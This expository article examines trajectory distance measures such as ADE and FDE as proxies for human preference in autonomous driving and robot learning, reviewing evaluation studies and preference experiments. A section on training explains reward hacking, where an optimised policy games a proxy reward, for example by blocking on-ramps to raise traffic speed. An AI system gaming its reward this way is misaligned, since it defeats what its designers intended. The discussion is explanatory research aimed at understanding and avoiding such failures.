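# Distance to a Reference Behavior as a Proxy for Human Preference

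## What it means to score behavior by distance to a reference

Engineers often score a robot or a driving system by how close its behavior comes to a recording of someone doing the task well. The score is a distance, which is zero when the system copies the recording exactly and grows as its behavior differs more from the recording. The distance is simple to compute, but its users usually want to know which of two behaviors people would prefer, and that is harder to measure.

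Suppose a car is approaching roadworks, and its software uses camera images to plan where the car will be over the next five seconds. A human driver once drove through the same scene with the cameras running, and the car's path was recorded. The plan's score is the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded positions at each moment. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, published 4,021 scenes for this kind of comparison, all of them rare or awkward situations from the logs of the robotaxi company Waymo. They store each path as four points a second, or 20 points over five seconds. Some of the cars in the logs were driving themselves, so a recorded path may not come from a human driver.

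### Terms and formulas

The planned path and the driven path are both trajectories, which are time-ordered sequences of the states an agent passes through. On the road, a state can be a position. For a robot arm, it may be the joint angles or just a camera image. The reference is the trajectory we measure the others against, usually a recorded expert demonstration. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. People who work on driving often call it a planner.

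Any distance between trajectories starts from a ground distance, the distance between two single moments. For positions, this can be the straight-line distance in metres. To compare images, Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, first pass each video frame through a visual encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and then measure the distance between two such lists.

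One also needs a rule for pairing the moments of one trajectory with the moments of the other. The simplest rule goes by the clock: first step with first step, second with second. Combined with the straight-line gap, it yields the two standard measures in driving, average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE). In the notation of the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), with $\hat{y}_t$ for the planned position at step $t$, $y_t$ for the reference position and $T$ for the number of steps:

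$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t \rVert_2 \qquad\qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{y}_T - y_T \rVert_2$$

Three hypothetical plans of 20 points each show how the measures differ. The first stays 1 m to the left of the reference, so its ADE and FDE are both 1 m. The second drifts 10 cm further from the reference at each point and ends 2 m away, which gives an ADE of 1.05 m and an FDE of 2 m. The third matches the reference except at five points in the middle, where it swerves 4 m away, so its ADE is 1 m and its FDE is zero. The three plans have nearly the same ADE, though a passenger would immediately notice the swerve in the third.

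Neither formula measures how the car moves from one point to the next. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian et al., 2026) points out that ADE treats each position in isolation, so it ignores accelerations and jerks (abrupt changes in acceleration). Other pairing rules can match positions from different times: dynamic time warping lets either trajectory stretch in time, the Fréchet distance keeps only the largest gap, and the optimal transport distance pairs states regardless of order.

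### Scoring a policy and training one

A distance to a reference is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. In evaluation, someone computes the distance for each of a few finished policies and ranks them by it. In training, a reinforcement learning algorithm tries out behaviors, receives a higher reward for a smaller distance, and adjusts the policy to increase the reward. Waymo's dataset has been used in both ways. Its public leaderboard lists ADE for the submitted models, and Xu and colleagues report that one of them, AutoVLA, was also trained with ADE as the reward.

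A distance used for evaluation only has to rank the given policies correctly, but one used for training has to be reliable on more policies. A training algorithm searches through policies that nobody has examined and moves towards small distances, even where a small distance doesn't indicate good behavior. The result is usually called reward hacking, where the policy scores well on the reward but does badly at what the reward was meant to measure.

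Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the difference precise. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns under the true reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ for the same under the proxy. The pair is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

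$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

For any finite set of policies, some proxies differ from the true reward in a non-trivial way but never rank two policies in the opposite order. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a proxy can avoid such reversals only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's total reward is a weighted sum, where the weights depend on how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Random choice allows small shifts of those weights in any feasible direction, and unless one of the two exceptions holds, some shift raises one total reward and lowers the other.

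This standard is strict because a single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no training run would come near that pair. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as conservative. The result for finite sets also does not guarantee that any particular distance is among the safe proxies.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a definition closer to practice, which starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. A quantity is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. For example, average traffic speed correlates with short commutes until a policy learns to raise it by blocking the on-ramps. In all five simulated environments tested, the proxy correlated with the true reward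 under the base policy, but unrestrained training on the proxy led to reward hacking. None of these proxies was a distance between trajectories, but the same reasoning applies. A correlation between distance and preference measured on ordinary behavior may not hold once training moves the policy away from that behavior.

### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

The score in the roadworks example is an open-loop score. Someone compares the software's plan with the recording, but no car follows the plan. In closed-loop evaluation, the car follows the plan, in a simulator or on a road. The next camera image shows the view from the car's new position, and the software plans again from there. Small errors can compound until the car is in a situation that the recorded driver never faced.

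Open-loop and closed-loop scores can disagree badly, and Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give four structural reasons:

- Open-loop evaluation tests a policy in the states the expert reached. Closed-loop evaluation tests it in the states it reaches by itself.
- Open-loop measures often penalize a sound alternative, such as passing an obstacle on the other side.
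- They usually lack any reaction from other road users, and any record of broken traffic rules.
- Closed-loop results depend on the controller that turns a plan into steering and braking, on the simulator's physics and on chance.

A policy can also score well against a recording with very little understanding of the scene. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that on nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, displacement error rewards a model for extrapolating the car's current motion.

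*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used published results for seven driving models to compare displacement error with closed-loop score in the simulator CARLA. The rank correlation was −0.36. Smaller errors tended to go with better driving, as hoped, but with only seven models this could easily be chance (p = 0.43). UniAD had the smallest error but the second-worst driving score. Seven models are too few to show that displacement error carries no information, but the results are reason enough not to choose a model by displacement error alone.

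Zhang and colleagues have more direct evidence. In simulated scenes rebuilt from real logs, one model's plans were closer to the human path in episodes that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 m) than in episodes the car completed (2.0 m). This comparison is loose because the episodes involved different situations. In a tighter test, they smoothed each plan while holding its endpoint fixed, which changed its average distance from the human path by about 3 cm. The closed-loop score rose from 23.1 to 39.6 for the same model, and from 27.8 to 37.3 for UniAD, whose plans moved slightly farther from the human path.

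This does not count against open-loop evaluation in general, because an evaluation is open-loop whenever the plans it scores are not carried out, whether or not the score is a distance. Wang and colleagues also looked at an open-loop score that checks plans for collisions, lane departures and progress, and across eight models it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving. Conversely, *WorkIng* (2026), which presents a dataset of highway work zones, computed displacement error during closed-loop runs.

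A good closed-loop score does not show that people would prefer the planner's behavior either. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* that a planner may speed up where it should yield and still avoid a simulated collision.

### Four human judgments

Researchers ask people different questions to test whether a distance tracks human judgment. Some ask about preference, and others ask about perceived similarity, human-likeness or safety. A distance may track one of these judgments but not another.

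In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) use different questions to learn about preference and similarity. They show a person two robot trajectories and ask which one the person would rather have, or show three and ask which two are most alike. In their example, a robot carries a mug across a table with a laptop on it. A person may call two motions alike because both keep the mug low and away from the laptop, even though the paths look quite different. That answer doesn't show whether the person likes either motion. The separation is not perfect in practice, because some participants struggled to weigh one feature against another, so their answers about similarity may partly reflect preference.

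Whether behavior seems human is a separate question. Kenan, Bremner and Giuliani (2026), in *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations*, had 21 people watch a simulated robot arm write letters and rate each on a scale from robotic (0) to human (100), and the average was 71.5. *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a Turing-style test in which a person in a driving simulator met another car and had to judge whether a human or a machine was driving it. A driver can be rude and still pass that test if the rudeness seems human.

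To assess safety, Sun and colleagues showed annotators an expert's trajectory beside a planner's and asked whether the planner's departure added any threat. Over 151 difficult scenes from Waymo's dataset, the planner with the lowest ADE (2.44 m) added a threat in 65% of scenes, while the one with the highest (2.62 m) did so in 51%. The ADEs differ by only 18 cm, so the reversed order is weak evidence by itself, and "threat" here includes merely poor driving. The high rate of threats at a low ADE is stronger evidence that a low ADE doesn't ensure safety. Within a single planner's output, larger displacements did tend to go with more threats.

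One experiment shows how the same people can judge similarity and comfort differently. Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, drove 24 participants through a simulated stretch of English road in three automated styles. Two replayed human drivers, one defensive and one aggressive, and the third came from a machine-learned controller. Participants rated comfort on one day and naturalness on another, with "natural" meaning closest to their own driving. Naturalness here is therefore a judgment of similarity, while comfort is closer to preference, though not quite the same. Participants rated both human styles above the learned controller for comfort and naturalness. Of the two human styles, they found the defensive one more comfortable, but those with a taste for risk found the aggressive one more natural.

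In one case, the same data also show agreement between distance to a reference and people's ratings. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, computed the distance between each automated drive and the participant's own manual driving on the same road. Drives that were closer in speed, longitudinal jerk, lateral offset and yaw (the turning of the car about its vertical axis) tended to get higher ratings for both comfort and naturalness.

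### Why use a distance at all

Asking people to judge behavior is slow. For Waymo's dataset, labelers watched each scene, marked the critical moment, picked three trajectories from a set of candidates and scored them on safety, legality, reaction time, braking and efficiency. People also disagree. In Sun and colleagues' study, the three annotators who were project researchers gave largely consistent labels, but the others had trouble reconstructing a car's motion from a path drawn on an image.

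Scoring a new policy by distance requires no new raters and gives the same number every time. Closed-loop simulation also avoids raters, but Wang and colleagues say it takes hours per model and its results vary from run to run. Guan and colleagues therefore consider displacement errors useful for fast iteration but weak as final evidence.

A recorded reference is also useful in training because it saves people from having to write a reward by hand. For a self-driving car, they would have to weigh arrival time against comfort and traffic law, and much of this is hard to measure. Huey and colleagues train simulated robots from a single video, with no hand-written reward for the task.

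### What has to be true

For a small distance to stand for human preference, four assumptions must hold together.

1. People want what the reference shows. Many studies of automated driving have supposed that drivers prefer a style like their own. In the simulator study *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) this was true of only some participants, and the majority leaned towards a more passive style that adapted to traffic.

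2. The compared quantities are the ones people care about. When the researchers behind *FARPLS* (2024), a tool for labeling preferences between robot trajectories, interviewed people about their criteria, every participant put either safety or efficiency first. Participants also said they would consider contact force if they had the information. A list of positions does not contain it.

3. The matching rule penalizes what people mind. ADE charges the same for a metre towards a cyclist as for a metre away. Optimal transport can give full marks to a robot that performs the right steps in reverse, as Huey and colleagues show with a small counterexample.

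4. The link between distance and preference survives optimization. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

A team that only ranks a few finished policies can mostly ignore the last assumption, provided the policies resemble those for which someone has checked the distance against human preferences. The assumption still matters when a team picks the best of a thousand candidates by distance, because that is a form of optimization even if no algorithm trains on the score.

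## Choosing the reference: do people want what the expert did?

A small distance to the reference can indicate behavior people prefer only if they like what the reference shows. Work on personalized driving often takes this for granted. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), whose method *STAGE* adjusts how aggressively a car drives, say that people would expect a self-driving system to closely resemble their own habits. *StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personalized driving models, reports progress as closer alignment with human demonstrations.

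Researchers can use a driving simulator to test directly whether people want a car to drive as they do. They can record how someone drives and later replay the drive with the same person as a passenger. The replay's distance to that person's own driving is zero or nearly zero, so if people do want a car to drive as they do, they should like the replay best.

### Riding with one's own driving

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang et al., 2017) ran this test with 15 students. In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile simulated course with 14 driving tasks, such as merging onto an expressway. In a later session, the students rode through some of these tasks in four automated cars. One car replayed the student's own driving, and another replayed a different student's. The other two followed demonstrations the researchers had recorded, one aggressive and one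 defensive.

The students did not know that one of the cars drove like them. People in a pilot study had recognized their own driving from the simulator's quirks. One remembered stopping at an intersection after pressing a stiff brake too early. To prevent this, the researchers adjusted the brake and steering, changed the scenery and the surrounding cars, shuffled the tasks and smoothed out some of the sideways wobble on the expressway. For each task, the students rated every car on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, everyday preference and similarity to their own driving.

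To compare the styles, the researchers gave each drive a defensiveness score. They took features such as the distance to the car ahead, the braking distance before an intersection and the speed in a turn, put them on a common scale and averaged them.

The students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (matched-pairs t = −2.58, p = 0.012). The t-test pools four test tasks and so counts each student several times, which probably overstates the evidence. Nine of the 15 students preferred a different style from their own on at least one task. The other six rated their own style highest, or tied for highest, on every task.

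Preferences also changed with the task (p = 0.010). The gap was significant in only two of the four tasks: changing lanes around a slow car while another approached fast from behind, and turning left after stopping at a traffic light. In a simpler lane change, several students had driven more defensively than the defensive car, and the average preferred style was more aggressive than the students' own.

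On each task, between 80% and 93% of students preferred the car they thought drove most like them, and the defensiveness scores of the style they preferred and the style they thought was theirs correlated at 0.86. But between 46% and 67% failed to identify their actual style, and the defensiveness scores of their supposed and actual styles correlated modestly, at 0.40. After riding with a replay of their own lane change, one student said the car had left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

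These correlations don't show whether the students liked a style because they thought it was their own, or thought it was their own because they liked it. Either way, someone who asks for a car that drives "like me" may be unhappy with an accurate copy of their driving. The study also offered only four styles, in a simulator without motion, so it doesn't show which style the students would have chosen from a full range.

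### Other evidence from drivers

*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* repeated the comparison in a simulator that moves with the simulated car. Ten of the 42 participants stopped because of motion sickness. The other 32 rode along rural roads in two weather conditions with four driving styles, one of which mimicked their own. Most of them leaned towards a more passive style than their own.

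In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian surveyed a larger group, with no ride involved: 352 people recruited through social media, a polling site and university emails. Respondents answered matching questions about how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive, covering topics such as speed and lane changes. The researchers scored each answer 0 (cautious), 0.5 (moderate) or 1 (aggressive), and each average covered six questions. Driving more than 5 mph over the limit on the highway, for example, scored 1.

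| Group | Own driving, mean score | Expected of the car, mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.482 | 0.381 |
| Women | 0.470 | 0.336 |
| Men | 0.497 | 0.439 |

Craig and Nojoumian conclude that most people want a less aggressive version of their own driving. Respondents did want less aggression on average, but this is weaker evidence that each person wants a car that drives a little more calmly than they do. That claim depends on how each person's two answers compare, and the statistical test compared the two sets of scores as groups.

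People who said they trusted or somewhat trusted self-driving cars were an exception, as their two scores did not differ significantly. Craig and Nojoumian infer that this group wants a car that drives as its members do. But a test can miss a real difference, especially in a smaller group. All of these answers are also stated preferences. People may misjudge how they drive, as many of the students in the simulator did, and they may feel differently about a cautious car when they're in one behind a slow truck.

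Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let people set the car's driving style themselves. Fourteen participants drove a simulated highway, then rode along it in an automated car and used a screen to adjust settings such as following distance and how sharply the car accelerated. They felt the effect of each change immediately. With the settings they chose, the car drove at a lower average speed and with less jerk than they had, kept closer to the middle of the lane and left a longer time gap to the car ahead.

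This design avoids the problem of a short menu, but some of the difference may come from the software. Participants could not set the car's position within its lane, so the better centering may be how that controller drives. The larger following gap is more convincing evidence of what participants wanted because they could set it directly.

There is also evidence on the other side. In *Driving Like Yourself* (2026), 50 people compared a model personalized to a driver's style with a baseline, and 76% preferred the personalized model on one route and 72% on another. The paper interprets this as evidence that its measure of style agrees with human perception, so the result may reflect recognizing a style as much as wanting it. Participants also had no calmer version of the personalized model to choose. The 2025 study by Peng, Wei and colleagues is stronger evidence because closeness to a participant's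 own driving was associated with higher comfort ratings.

These results are compatible if passengers prefer a car that drives roughly as they do to one that drives quite differently, but would like it to be somewhat more careful than they are. Distance to the passenger's own driving would then predict preference among cars that drive very differently from the passenger, but would be unreliable among cars that drive similarly. None of these studies tested that pattern directly.

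### Demonstrations that people would not choose

Robot arms raise the same problem. Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera studied how people want a robot to do household tasks. According to *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration* (2026), a news release from the journal's publisher, ELSP, each person first demonstrated a task, such as putting a dish into a dishwasher. The robot then estimated the person's preference over a series of interactions and reproduced the task accordingly. On the next task, such as closing the dishwasher, it tried to reuse what it had learned.

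Hertel and colleagues optimized the robot's versions of a task for several objectives and used options from the Pareto front, the set of motions that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another. They tested a limited set of these options and the choice of objectives in a study with 10 people. In the main study, 20 people used a graphical interface to explore the possibilities for several tasks.

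People wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had when demonstrating the tasks, and the researchers found no overall preference for human-like motion. Preferences, including how smooth the motion should be, varied between people and between tasks. The tasks were short and the robot was a single arm, so the results may not carry over to longer tasks or to humanoid robots.

There are two possible reasons for a gap like this. People may want a robot to behave differently from how they behave themselves, as a driver who enjoys speed may dislike it as a passenger. Or they may be unable to show what they want. Guiding a robot arm is awkward, so a jerky demonstration may only mean that the person found the arm hard to guide. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) say that learning a reward from demonstrations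 often struggles in robotics, partly because high-quality demonstrations are hard to get. Asking people to compare pairs of trajectories avoids this difficulty, but each answer carries little information, so Palan, Landolfi and colleagues combine demonstrations with comparisons.

When people's demonstrations don't match their preferences because they can't show what they want, a more skilled demonstrator or a better interface may solve the problem. But if they want the robot to behave differently from how they do, even a perfect recording of their own behavior would be the wrong reference.

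A distance treats the flaws in a demonstration as part of the target. Suppose someone guides a robot's hand along a straight line of 1 m at 10 cm per second, but hesitates for two seconds halfway. The recording lasts 12 seconds. A robot that copies it exactly, including the hesitation, has an ADE of zero. Another moves at the same speed without stopping, reaches the end after 10 seconds and waits there. It gets up to 20 cm ahead of the recording, and its ADE is about 8 cm. Most people would presumably prefer the second robot. Matching rules that stretch time can remove the penalty for skipping a pause, but not the penalty for avoiding a detour or smoothing a shaky path.

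### Whose behavior to record

The evidence against using people's own behavior as the reference doesn't extend to demonstrations in general. In Basu and colleagues' study, the defensive car that many students preferred also followed a demonstration, but its driver had set out to drive defensively. Someone who collects references can likewise ask drivers to demonstrate the behavior a passenger would want, instead of recording how they happen to drive.

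When a task takes skill, the reference is usually an expert, because a good surgeon or a professional driver can show things that most users could not. But skill doesn't settle questions of taste, such as how much time to give up for a smoother ride, and experts disagree about these too. *Learning from Diverse Experts* notes that most methods for imitating experts assume all the demonstrations reflect the same preferences. It proposes a method that learns from several experts who weigh the criteria differently.

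A person's own behavior still has some advantages as a reference, since it is easy to collect and may show habits that an expert's recording would miss, such as which side of a corridor the person likes to walk on. It seems reasonable to start from it and let the person adjust it, provided nobody treats the remaining distance as a measure of dissatisfaction.

### An obstacle with two ways round

Even a recording that everyone likes can be a poor reference if it shows only one of several good options. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide can pass on either side of a 1 m wide obstacle in the middle of an empty road, and the recorded driver went left. To miss the obstacle, the car's center has to be more than 1.4 m to the left or right of the obstacle's center.

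Each path has 20 points, and all the paths move forward at the same rate, so they differ only in sideways position. The recorded path is straight for four points, is 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m to the left at the next three, stays 2 m to the left for six points, and returns the same way. On average, it is 0.9 m to the left of a straight line.

A plan that drives straight into the obstacle therefore has an ADE of 0.9 m. A plan that mirrors the recording and passes safely on the right has an ADE of 1.8 m. By this measure, hitting the obstacle is twice as good as avoiding it on the other side. Final displacement error cannot distinguish the two plans, because all three paths end at the same point.

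The numbers don't depend on the details of the detour. Let $d_t$ be the recorded car's distance to the left of the straight line at step $t$, and consider plans that follow $s \cdot d_t$ for some number $s$ between −1 and 1. With $s = 1$ the plan copies the recording, with $s = 0$ it goes straight, and with $s = -1$ it passes on the right. Then

$$\text{ADE}(s) = (1 - s)\,\bar{d}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average of $d_t$, here 0.9 m. The error falls steadily as $s$ goes from −1 to 1. If a training algorithm starts with a policy that passes on the right and makes small changes of this kind to reduce the error, it will move the path into the obstacle before it comes out on the left. A plan with $s = 0.6$ swings only 1.2 m to the left and still hits the obstacle, but its ADE is just 0.36 m.

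Adding a recording of a second driver who passes on the right makes the score worse if someone averages the two recordings into a single path. The left and right detours cancel, so the reference runs straight through the obstacle. A plan that hits the obstacle then gets a perfect score, while both safe plans have an ADE of 0.9 m. With only the left-hand recording as the reference, at least one safe plan got a perfect score.

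Averaging the two distances instead of the two paths does not fix this. A plan that passes on the left is 0 m from one recording and 1.8 m from the other, so its average is 0.9 m. The collision is 0.9 m from both, which gives the same average. With squared distances the collision even wins, because the average over the two recordings is proportional to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - s)^2 + (1 + s)^2\right] = 1 + s^2$$

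and this is smallest at $s = 0$. A model that has to output one path, and that learns by minimizing squared distance to both recordings, will therefore aim for the obstacle.

Taking the distance to the nearer recording works better:

| Plan | ADE to left recording | ADE to averaged path | Average of both ADEs | ADE to nearer recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | 0 m | 0.9 m | 0.9 m | 0 m |
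| Drive into the obstacle | 0.9 m | 0 m | 0.9 m | 0.9 m |
| Pass on the right | 1.8 m | 0.9 m | 0.9 m | 0 m |

Scoring each plan against the nearer recording ranks both safe routes ahead of the head-on collision, but the plan that swings 1.2 m to the left still scores 0.36 m. A car that brakes and waits behind the obstacle scores badly because both recorded cars drive on. Waiting may be the best choice when there is oncoming traffic, so the references need to include a recording of each acceptable option.

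The rule also treats all recordings as equally good. If one driver passed slowly and the other raced past, a plan can get a perfect score by copying either. Waymo deals with this in its dataset by having people rate several trajectories for each scene, and some work on robot manipulation uses people's rankings to learn the distance itself.

### Editing the recording

Someone who knows how people's wishes differ from the recording can edit the recording. Smoothing is the simplest edit, and the dishwasher study suggests that people would welcome it. Basu and colleagues smoothed their recordings to disguise them, but their method also shows how to limit the side effects. Their filter changed only the car's sideways position, so the gaps to the cars ahead and behind stayed the same. In their example, it cut the sideways variance by 15%.

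Making a drive more defensive is harder. A replay preserves every aspect of a person's driving style, and *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* points out that it is difficult to change one aspect in isolation. If an editor slows a recorded car down, the other cars still move as recorded, so a merge that was safe at the original speed may now put the car in front of a truck. The editor has to run the new drive in a simulator where the other cars react, or at least check it again for collisions, and then test whether passengers like it better.

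Another option is to leave the recording unchanged but give it less weight. In *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024), similarity to a demonstration is one of several objectives for a mobile robot, and users can adjust its weight after training. If the demonstration followed the wall, for instance, a user can keep that behavior or favor a more efficient path instead. STAGE offers a similar control for cars, letting the user set the style with a number.

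Such controls can also produce better references. Shah and colleagues' participants each found settings they liked as a passenger. A recording of a drive with those settings would be a more defensible reference than a recording of the same person driving, at least for the highway on which they chose the settings.

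## Choosing what to compare: positions, speeds or poses

Comparing a behavior with a reference requires choosing which quantities to compare. A distance between whole trajectories leaves out whatever the ground distance between single moments leaves out. If a robot moves a cup of coffee along the recorded path but holds it upside down, a ground distance that uses only the hand's position is zero at every moment. The distance between the trajectories is then also zero, whether one averages the gaps, takes the largest or stretches the timing. The survey *Motion Similarity Modeling* (2020) similarly notes that the result of dynamic time warping (DTW) depends on the compared features and the distance function as well as on the algorithm.

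### Setting the scale

Even with positions alone, someone has to choose a scale. Suppose the reference car is in the middle of its lane. Car A is 2 m behind it, and car B is level with it but 1 m to the side. Write $\Delta_{\text{long}}$ for the gap along the lane, $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ for the gap across it, and $a$ and $b$ for the number of metres that count as one unit in each direction:

$$d = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{long}}}{a}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{b}\right)^2}$$

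With $a = b = 1$ this is the plain distance, and car B is closer (1 against 2). If 4 m along the lane counts as much as 1 m sideways, car A is closer (0.5 against 1). Car A is closer whenever 1 m sideways counts for more than 2 m along the lane.

On an open road, the second scale seems better. In a 3.5 m lane, a car 1.8 m wide has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so car B is over the line. At 50 km/h, car A is only 0.14 seconds late. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score also allows four times as much error along the lane as across it. But no single ratio suits every scene, because stopping 2 m too far forward at a pedestrian crossing can put the car among the pedestrians. The formula also gives the same distance for 2 m ahead as for 2 m behind, which is wrong when the car is following a truck that has just braked.

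The choice is harder when the quantities have different units. In *Distance Metrics and Algorithms for Task Space Path Optimization*, Holladay and Srinivasa define a distance between two poses of a robot's hand that combines the straight-line gap with the angle of rotation between them. Suppose one robot holds a cup upright but 10 cm from where it should be, and another holds it in the right place but tilted by 45°, or 0.79 radians. The tilted cup is further from the reference if position is measured in metres, because its error is 0.79 and the upright cup's is 0.1, but in centimetres the upright cup's error becomes 10 and it is further.

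A common remedy is to divide each quantity by how much it varies in the demonstrations. This removes the units but gives a large weight to anything that hardly varies. The large weight is right for a cup that every demonstrator kept within 2° of upright, since a tilt of 45° should count as a huge error. But if every demonstrator happened to work at a table of the same height, a slightly higher table also counts as a huge error, even though nobody minds the difference.

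Scaling matters for whole bodies too. In *What is the Best Automated Metric for Text to Motion Generation?*, Voas, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied software that animates a human figure from a description such as "a person is making a high kick". They suspected that the figure's movement across the floor could outweigh the errors in its limbs, so they tried different weights for that movement and for position, velocity and acceleration. People rated 1,400 motions for how natural they looked and how well they fitted the description. For single motions, the errors against a reference correlated only weakly with these ratings. The correlation was strong when errors and ratings were averaged over all of each model's motions, but the comparison covered just four models.

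### Positions or speeds

A distance can also compare how things move instead of where they are. Suppose two people follow a reference walker at the same forward speed. One stays 1 m to the left. The other weaves smoothly from side to side, up to 20 cm each way, completing a full cycle every two seconds.

| Walker | Average gap in position | Average gap in velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m to the left | 1 m | 0 m/s |
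| Weaving | 0.13 m | 0.4 m/s |

The weaving walker is far closer to the reference in position, but the other walker is far closer in velocity. Most people would probably say that the weaving walker moves less like the reference.

Turnwald, Eger and Wollherr (2016), in *Investigating similarity measures for locomotor trajectories based on the human perception*, looked for the measure that best reproduces people's judgments of similarity. They used a questionnaire about differences between walking motions to evaluate three measures: the average Euclidean distance, dynamic time warping (DTW), and the longest common subsequence, which counts how many moments of two motions match in order within some tolerance. DTW did best when it compared the derivatives of the path and speed (how fast each was changing) instead of their absolute values.

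This is a reason to try derivatives when people judge how someone walks, but not to drop positions in general. A car that matches the reference's driving one lane to the left has a velocity gap of zero, even though it may be facing oncoming traffic. When location matters, the ground distance needs both position and velocity, and someone has to choose their relative scale.

Derivatives also amplify noise. In a recording with 10 frames a second, a 1 cm error in a single frame changes the estimated velocity by 0.1 m/s and the estimated acceleration by up to 2 m/s², about the deceleration of a car braking noticeably. Smoothing the recording first reduces this, but too much smoothing removes real jerks that people would feel.

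Experiments on animated bodies disagree about how well these quantities match perception. Justice, Adkins and colleagues (2022), in *Do We Measure What We Perceive?*, showed 62 people pairs of hand animations and asked how similar the animations in each pair were. One animation was usually a copy of the other with the finger movements smoothed, the joints bent by a constant angle, jitter added or the fingers frozen. A straight-line fit on position distance accounted for 6% of the variation in average ratings between conditions, compared with 3% for joint rotation and 15% for angular velocity.

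The low figure for position is partly due to the design, because the researchers made position distances equal across the alterations at each level of intensity. It still shows that people can see very different amounts of change at the same average displacement. Angular velocity did better, but 15% is too little to rely on.

By contrast, *Metrics of the perception of body movement* (2008) reports that perceived similarity closely followed the distances between joint trajectories after time alignment. This held for two ways of asking about similarity, and for both stick figures and moving points of light. The motions in that study were blends of one another in varying proportions. A position distance may work well for motions that differ gradually and in the same way, but fail when one motion has a jitter and another has a constant offset. This is only a possible explanation, because the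 two studies also differ in other ways.

### Joints, hands and objects

For a robot arm, one can compare the joint angles, the position of the hand, or the pose of the object it is moving. Joint angles are easy to record, but very different angles can put the hand in the same position. Take an arm with two 50 cm links that moves in a plane. The hand is in the same place with the shoulder at 0° and the elbow at 90° as with the shoulder at 90° and the elbow at −90°, even though the shoulder angles differ by 90° and the elbow angles by 180°.

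The same error in an angle also has a larger effect at some joints than at others. When this arm is straight, 5° at the shoulder moves the hand almost 9 cm, while 5° at the elbow moves it about 4 cm. Angles also wrap around, so simple subtraction gives a difference of 358° between 359° and 1°, which are only 2° apart.

There is some evidence that people compare positions when they judge how similar two motions are. In Krüger, Baumann and colleagues (2011), *A study on perceptual similarity of human motion*, people saw a reference motion and two others, and voted on which of the two was more similar to it. The researchers expected distances based on joint angles to match the votes better when people watched stick figures. But over more than 1,000 votes, distances based on the positions of body points matched better, for both stick figures and points of light.

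Holladay and Srinivasa compare hand paths because a robot can reproduce the same hand motion with different joint angles when the recorded ones would cause a collision. Operators guided a robot's arms by hand to record 24 demonstrations. An optimizer then looked for arm motions that kept the robot's hand close to its demonstrated path, avoided collisions and respected the joint limits. In one case, replaying the recorded joint angles would have driven the arm into a table that was not there during the demonstration. The optimizer found joint angles that avoided the table and still reproduced the hand's motion.

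Holladay and Srinivasa also used a distance that compares only the shape of the paths. To compute it, they moved, turned and resized one path to fit the other as closely as possible, then measured the remaining gap. This suits a robot that has to draw the letter A but may draw it anywhere. They did not ask people to rate the results, so their work shows what such distances make possible but not which one people would agree with.

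A hand path does not specify the elbow's position, which matters to someone sitting next to the robot. The optimizer handled obstacles through separate constraints, and a score based on hand paths needs a similar check.

Comparing the object's pose often reflects more closely what people want from a household robot, since they care whether the plate ends up in the rack and not how the robot grips it. But the plate doesn't move until the robot touches it, so until then the distance is the same whether the hand approaches gently or knocks over a glass on the way. When the only record is a video, the object's pose may be unavailable, so researchers often compare learned image features instead.

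### Comparing different bodies

When a robot copies a person, the two may have different joints, in which case one set of joint angles can't be subtracted from the other. Dietzel and Martin (2024) faced this problem with a dancer and a small robot arm in *Assessing Similarity Measures for the Evaluation of Human-Robot Motion Correspondence*. The dancer's data were the positions of points from the shoulder to the fingers, and the robot's were five joint angles.

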